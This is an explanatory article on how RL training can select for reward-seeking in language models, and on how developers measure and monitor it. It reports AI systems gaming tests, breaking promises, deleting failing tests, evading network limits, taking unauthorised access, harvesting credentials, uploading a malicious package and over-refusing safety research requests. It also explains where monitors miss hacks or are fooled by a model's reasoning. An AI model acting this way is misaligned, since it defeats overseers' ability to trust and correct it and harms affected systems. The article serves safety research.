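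*Physics of RL* also introduces the "learnability" of a motivation's skill: some motivations spread because their rewards improve faster with training. For example, explicit reasoning about reward might start out ineffective but help a model discover better strategies. Suppose this reasoning initially earns 0.1 less reward than the alternative, but the difference improves by 0.002 per update. A forecast based on step 0 would predict that it disappears. With $\eta = 1$, its odds do fall to 8% of their initial value after 50 updates, but they recover fully by update 100 and are hundreds of millions of times their initial value by update 200.

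Even when training strongly favours one motivation, it may favour others just as much. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favour equally, so selection alone cannot explain why a model would have that one. According to *Fitness-Seekers*, it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Inoculation prompting, which openly permits an exploit during training, may let a model with good motivations earn nearly as much reward as a reward-seeking model.

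The reward function can also change which motivation has the advantage. A commenter on *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* disputes the claim that RL inherently favours reasoning aimed only at outcomes. A reward could count a good outcome only when the reasoning behind it was acceptable, which would shift the advantage if the grader can assess that reasoning reliably.

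### Predicting preferences from training history

The toy models above start with assumed motivations. Brown and Young instead used data from their mazes to fit a model of what agents value. They had already found that agents in these mazes rank coloured shapes fairly consistently. They added agents trained with a distractor object, which raised the total from 108 to 298. For each pair of objects, they ran an agent through 100 mazes and recorded which object it reached first, if either.

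Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers $w$, one per colour or shape. An object with features $\phi$ has the value

$$v = \phi \cdot S w.$$

The saliency matrix $S$ determines how quickly agents learn to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others. An agent facing a single object of value $v$ reaches it with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$. The method simulates the agent's training stages in order, adjusting $w$ by gradient ascent to make the agent more likely to reach the goal, with an entropy bonus of strength $\tau$. Training on a goal without a distractor moves the goal's value towards $1/\tau$.

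If $S$ is the identity matrix, each stage divides the missing value equally between the goal's colour and its shape. Take $1/\tau = 4$ and an agent trained first on a red cross and then on a black cross:

| | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After the black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In the second stage, the cross shape already supplies half the required value, which leaves only 2 points to learn. The agent therefore assigns more value to red than to black, although its latest training rewarded black. Given a red ring and a black ring, it should choose the red one about 2.7 times as often, and this preference would reverse if the stages were swapped.

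The real agents showed all three effects, as they continued to value features from the first stage, valued repeated features more strongly, and learned less about a new feature when it appeared alongside a familiar one. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas the earlier maze agents favoured colour, preferring a yellow gem to a red line. If a shape is twice as salient as a colour, it receives four fifths of the value from a first stage of training, because each feature's share is proportional to the square of its salience.

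The method used one set of 57 fitted constants for all 298 agents. Brown and Young found that its predictions were closer to the observed outcomes than those of four altered versions and a random baseline in every test. Constants fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored everything before the last stage did worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages came close to the full method. Training history therefore mattered a good deal in these mazes, but the order of the stages mattered only a little.

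A developer can repeat the simulation without one of the stages to see which stage produced a preference. The evidence is limited to one network design, one algorithm and one seed per agent. The method also needs a list of relevant features, which is easy to write for coloured shapes but much harder for a language model.

### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

Ordinary counts of behaviour may miss reward-seeking, which is a motivation. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking with two cases. The boat that circled for points was hacking its reward but not seeking it, because it had no concept of reward. A model that could hardcode the answers to a test, and refrains only because it expects a grader to notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. Its transcript may look identical to that of a model that never considered cheating.

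In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their grader. They studied four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from an RL run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on thousands of synthetic articles, memos and transcripts that presented the grader's preferences as fact. Stating these preferences in the prompt would not have worked well, because a model may recognise the statement as a test.

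Describing only the grader's preference caused a different problem. Models inferred that users or developers wanted the same thing, so following the grader could not be told apart from serving the user. The solution was to make two copies of each checkpoint. In one, the documents said that the grader prefers style $f$ and, say, users prefer the opposite. In the other, the preferences were swapped. The group's summary for OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

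$$\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite}).$$

The styles were harmless choices in Python, such as single or double quotation marks. The group compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, and those three with one another. Testing all six pairings with three styles in two directions required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints in all three pairings that included the grader. This increase was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two. In the three pairings without the grader, the gaps stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had merely absorbed documents better, those gaps should have grown too.

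The pattern was the same for honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but then it can finish the job only by using that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

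The belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before the documents, so most of the gap came from the model becoming honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

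Counting how often the model wrote about graders would have been much less informative, because the rate barely differed between two checkpoints of the o3 lineage. They reasoned openly about graders in 30% and 32% of transcripts in evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking.

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please one authority. The method mostly identified the right one, but the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, which the models learned to pass by editing the test files. The gap for one coding style, averaged over the grader pairings, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

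These results show that sensitivity to the grader increased, but not what caused the increase, because the reward-hacking models had both more RL than the original models and tests they could edit. A reader commenting on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* suggests that pretraining already gives models concepts such as tests and graders, and that RL strengthens these concepts whenever they help to earn reward. This suggestion fits the selection account, and researchers could test it by suppressing those concepts inside the network during training.

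### Why Olmo 3 did not show the effect

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL on checkable answers. The effect did not appear. There are several possible reasons, and they have different implications for the o3 result.

The measurement may have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and fine-tuning recipe extensively before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor setup. Models sometimes recalled the implanted facts when asked directly but did not use them while coding. A difference in fine-tuning method is a less likely explanation. The o3 checkpoints had all their weights fine-tuned, whereas vigji's published materials include adapters, which are small add-on weights. But gpt-oss-120b was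 also fine-tuned with adapters and showed large gaps.

Olmo's training may instead have selected less strongly for this trait. In the selection equation, the change depends on the step size, the number of updates and the advantage of following the grader. If the graders in Olmo's environments nearly always rewarded the intended behaviour, that advantage would have been close to zero, and longer training would have changed the trait little. RL does seem able to change a related trait in this model family. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites a comparison of two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model that differ only in about three extra weeks of RL. The version trained for longer remarked about twice as often that it was being evaluated. This does not contradict vigji's result, because a model can notice a test without acting to please its grader.

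The starting points also differed. Olmo had gone through supervised fine-tuning and training on preference pairs before RL, which may have made it more likely to follow users from the start. Such training doesn't always have that effect, since the released version of gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards following the grader.

Finally, the increase may be specific to o3. The evidence for a rise during ordinary capabilities training comes from a single run, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. The reward-hacking models independently support the method, but they learned from tests that they could tamper with.

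Of these explanations, a failed measurement and weak pressure seem the most plausible, but we cannot tell them apart from the null result alone. The null result doesn't undermine the o3 finding, but it weakens any claim that RL on checkable answers generally produces reward-seeking. A direct test would be to train one copy of Olmo on coding tasks whose tests it can edit and another on the same tasks with the tests locked, then measure the grader gap in both. A large gap in only the first copy would show that the method works on Olmo and that exploitable tests are a cause of reward-seeking.

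## Monitoring a large training run while it happens

The comparison suggested for Olmo would take place after training, when there is time to analyse the results. During a large run, a developer may have only days to decide whether to continue, and the run produces far more transcripts than people can read. A small random sample will probably miss rare behaviour. If one episode in 10,000 contains a serious exploit, someone who reads 500 episodes has about a 5% chance of seeing one.

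Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) and *System Card* (2026) describe how the company dealt with this for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it announced in April 2026. It offered the model only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

### Reviewing environments before training

For a language model, an RL environment consists of a task, the tools for doing it, and the code or grader model that computes the reward. A flaw in an environment affects every episode that uses it, so it is much better to find flaws before training. Anthropic reviewed environments for possible reward hacks and for mismatches between a prompt's instructions and the behaviour that earns reward, and fixed the numerous problems it found. It has not measured how many problems the review misses, but the model's behaviour in training showed that some flawed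 environments had passed the review.

A separate review looked for environments that might teach a model to seek power. It scored them on whether they encouraged real-world goals beyond the task, and whether gaining resources or influence would help earn a high reward. No environment scored highly, and people who read the highest-scoring ones found nothing concerning. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a later report by the company, thezvi notes that such a check is weak because it assumes the model will do the task in the expected way. An accidentally impossible task may reward something no reviewer considered.

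### Summarising hundreds of thousands of transcripts

During training, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts. Tools based on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised each transcript in stages and rated every summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers then read summaries and the related transcripts at many points in the run. The review produced these estimates:

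| Behaviour | Share of training episodes |
|---|---|
| Tried to get round network restrictions and reach the internet | about 0.05% |
| Succeeded in doing so | about 0.01% |
| Gained more access to its computer than the task allowed, after being blocked | about 0.2% |

In a sample of 300,000 transcripts, these rates correspond to 150, 30 and 600 cases. The model used the internet to download data that let it shortcut its task, which is a form of reward hacking. Prompting it to avoid such actions did not always work. The model also sometimes deleted failing tests instead of fixing the code. The researchers found no clear case of deceptive or very surprising behaviour that was unrelated to solving the task.

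### What the 90% recall figure measures

These rates exclude cases the monitoring misses. To estimate recall, the share of real cases that a monitor catches, Anthropic ran one key component of its monitoring on transcripts with known problems. Anthropic does not say which component, and a correction dated 10 April 2026 clarified that the test did not cover the full system. The component reliably detected several datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. It also detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks.

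A hack counted as detected if the component flagged it often enough that the company would have rated it a severe issue had it emerged in training. The 90% is therefore the share of hacks detected, not the share of episodes flagged. If a hack occurs in 1,000 episodes and 300 flags are enough for a severe rating, a monitor that flags 300 of them has detected the hack despite missing 70% of the episodes. This is good enough for a developer who plans to repair the environment, because a few confirmed cases will reveal the flaw. But a developer who used the flags to remove bad examples from a dataset would leave 700 of them in.

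The component missed these hacks or did not detect them reliably:

- The model tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, which the monitor classed as inefficient tool use.
- The model did only the part of a task that would be graded, or looked for tasks that offered free points.
- The model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it.
- The prompt had described the hack as permissible, as part of inoculation prompting.

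A monitor can mistake a partly finished task or a confident wrong answer for ordinary work, and it may need the correct answer or the grading rules to recognise the problem. The missed hack under inoculation prompting shows that one safety measure can make a behaviour harder for another to detect. Recall also falls when a model deliberately disguises its hacks. The test used known hacks, so it cannot measure recall on new kinds.

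Catching more cases usually means more false alarms, which people have to deal with. When the company monitors its staff's use of AI, a second stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold. According to thezvi, this stage also discarded most of the true cases in two of the tests. Researchers then read around 50 of the remaining transcripts a week.

OpenAI tried a simpler monitor on one of its frontier training runs. It prompted GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, to look for reward hacking in the new model's written reasoning, and found this very effective.

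### Searching the model's activations

A monitor that reads text can miss anything the model does not write down. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore also monitored internal activations, for the first time on this scale. It used a sparse autoencoder, which resembles the crosscoders described earlier but learns a dictionary of features for a single model. The procedure was as follows:

1. Compare the activations on pairs of texts that differ in one concept, such as deception, reward hacking or distress, and pick out the features that respond to it.
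2. Sample transcripts from training at intervals and record the highest activation of each feature in each transcript.
3. Flag a transcript if this maximum is in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.
4. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts and discard groups with an uninteresting cause, such as a model writing fiction about a deceitful character.
5. Filter the rest for concerning behaviour and read the worst groups by hand.

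The fourth step is important because a top-1% threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, so with 50 independent features it would flag about 39% of them for at least one feature.

In one flagged episode, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for information about scoring. It eventually found the grading criteria. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it planned this. Emptying the files was a valid solution, and a reader of the transcript might have let it pass. The concern was that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as moral ones.

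Feature labels need careful interpretation. When the researchers artificially strengthened features related to forbidden actions, the model became more likely to take such actions in some contexts and more cautious in others. A high activation is therefore a reason to read a transcript, but it does not measure intent. Still, reading the text alone would have missed a small number of training episodes in which the internal analyses showed the model appearing to reason about how a grader would score its work without writing any of this down.

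### Why monitors stay out of the reward

It can be better to detect bad behaviour without penalising it directly, because a penalty for being flagged also rewards bad behaviour that the monitor can't detect. Suppose 10% of episodes contain a hack and the monitor detects 99% of these. With a penalty, detected hacks earn less reward than honest work, while undetected ones still earn more. Suppose also that each update, under the natural-gradient rule from the previous section, multiplies the odds of an undetected hack against honest work by $e^{0.1}$ and those of a detected hack by $e^{-0.1}$. After 70 updates, the monitor flags fewer than one episode in 20,000, but about 55% of all episodes contain a hack.

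Anthropic calls this kind of overfitting "Goodharting". To limit it, the company separates its checks in the way that machine-learning researchers separate training, validation and test data:

| Role | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Monitoring during training, audits, monitoring after deployment | Discover problems |
| Validation | A simple, fixed evaluation that recreates a discovered problem | Compare possible fixes |
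| Training | Data from a different distribution | Fix the problem |

For example, models had begun to refuse too many requests for help with AI safety research. The company traced this to an imbalance between existing datasets, which made the model refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. It corrected the balance without training on any safety research requests, so any improvement on them would have to come from generalisation.

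The separation is incomplete because the monitors still influence what developers fix. But repairing an environment creates much less pressure to evade the monitor than penalising flagged behaviour does. If the repair removes the reward for a hack, it does so even for versions the monitor wouldn't recognise. Hacks that the monitor misses can still survive in other environments.

### Reasoning text exposed to the reward

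Anthropic also tries not to reward or penalise a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because doing so could teach the model to write harmless-looking reasoning. In April 2026, the company disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to this reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. The affected episodes involved operating graphical interfaces, office tasks and a small set of science and maths environments. The same fault had been present when the company trained two earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

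A later report, which thezvi quotes, estimates how many of the exposed episodes were used in training: 5.1% of the total for Mythos Preview, 0.2% for Opus 4.6, and 2.7% for the newer Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company acknowledged that it found more leaks after believing it had fixed almost all of them.

The leak's effect on the model is hard to isolate. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In transcripts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The company later concluded that the leak had made the model's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. But Mythos Preview was also more capable than its predecessors, and only a comparison run without the leak could separate the two causes.

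Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the company should have caught the error much sooner. A separate, earlier error, which exposed reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, had served as a warning. Checking the exact input to the reward in 100 random episodes would probably have revealed the larger leak, which affected 8% of episodes. A sample of that size contains at least one exposed episode more than 99.9% of the time at a rate of 8%, but only 1% of the time at a rate of 0.01%.

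Redwood Research suggests another test, which also works for rare leaks because a program can run it on many episodes. The program changes only the reasoning in a finished transcript and recomputes the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward code has access to the reasoning. The critics estimate that noticing the error in the earlier models would have taken a few hours of work, and building a fairly reliable process a couple of person-weeks. They describe their account of what went wrong inside the company as speculation. They also praise the company for disclosing the error and note that its case for the model's safety did not rely much on readable reasoning.

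The later leaks strengthen the criticism of the process. They also suggest that the estimate of a couple of weeks may have been optimistic, since the company traced the problem to several separate misconfigurations.

### A rollback, a freeze and a pause

Monitoring is most useful when it lets developers change a run before an unwanted behaviour becomes established. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of RL training on Mythos Preview. The model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept adding disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty, which would have looked like progress on a reward curve. The company returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments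 and resumed training.

The company again went back to an earlier point in training while working on the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5. One supervised dataset contained examples of bad behaviour followed by an honest report of it, and was meant to teach only the honest reporting. Because of a bug, the model learned the bad behaviour too. According to the company's report, quoted by thezvi, the model became about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable stage to continue misbehaviour that testers had written into its earlier turns. Fixing the bug largely corrected this, but the company still restarted from before the faulty dataset.

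By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use, which gives a rough idea of how many faulty ones the earlier checks had missed. The problems ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks, and Anthropic reinstated the flagged environments only after they were repaired.

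Some of the failures happened because reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The whole process therefore has lower recall than the monitor alone. If a monitor catches 90% of flawed environments and reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of its correct flags, the process catches only 72%.

That summer, the company paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks because Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, not during training. It discovered this by searching old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the pause gave the company time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments. OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in RL after its own agents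 hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

For evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It modified the RL version so that training would not encourage models to evade it. Ending an episode can act as a penalty, which would make the monitor part of the reward.

### What the monitoring missed

Before Anthropic made Mythos Preview widely available inside the company, staff tested it for 24 hours for signs of misalignment and found no reason to hold it back. In later internal use, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, the model was asked to stop a single evaluation and took down similar evaluations for all users. In others, it searched the memory of running programs for login credentials. Monitoring during training had shown loosely similar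 reward hacks, but "it was not clear how these would generalize to real use".

The 24-hour review missed the worst behaviour partly because its automated tester could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, and partly because the behaviour was rare. Monitoring of internal use found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. Testers would need about three million transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one such case, unless their tests made the behaviour more likely.

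In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations. The prompts had said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. Anthropic had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its pre-release audits. None of its tests had combined conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

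Afterwards, the company searched stored training transcripts for mild forms of the same biased reasoning, in which a model recognises a constraint, argues its way round it and then violates it. It also tested several models in a simulation of the incidents.

| Model | Biased reasoning early in RL | Midway | Late | Simulated runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 21% |
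| Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 33% |

Late in training, Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of biased reasoning among these models, yet it did by far the worst in the simulation. A developer tracking that rate during training would have seen it fall and probably felt reassured. The models trained on different mixes of environments, and the automated tester was actively trying to provoke harmful actions, so the figures do not give an exact ranking. But they are good evidence that counts of mild misbehaviour in training can be a poor guide to severe misbehaviour elsewhere.

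Anthropic found no single root cause, but one likely contributor was its choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Only one was trained in environments that reward a model for accepting that a blocked task cannot be done. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and staff found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out those environments a mistake.

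The incidents also exposed a weakness in one monitor of internal use. When the company ran this monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. When given the actions and their results without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

To study how hacking in training generalises, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It had misbehaved less before this training, so the hacking was very likely the cause. In a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.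 The experiment does not establish how much hacking is tolerable in a normal run, because a normal training mix contains a much smaller share of exploitable environments.

### What outsiders can inspect

People outside a company mostly see summaries. They can read that 0.2% of episodes involved unauthorised access, but they cannot check the figure against the transcripts. Reviewers sometimes get more access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read the redacted passages of Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate.

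Such reviewers can disagree in public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on non-public material and found that part of a later Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The disagreement was about the model's ability to automate research, not its training record, but reviewers could check training claims in the same way.

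For the investigation of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide-ranging access for an initial eight weeks, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. Access to the wider record matters because the company's own searches can miss incidents. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed the fourth, which was discovered while staff were assembling transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from RL environments. It filtered them for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million selected, and found no further incidents of similar severity. It has also published the full Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyse.

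Open checkpoints let outsiders run tests that the developer never thought of, as vigji did with Olmo 3. To trace a behaviour to a particular environment, outsiders also need the training rollouts and rewards, or enough computing power to repeat part of the run.
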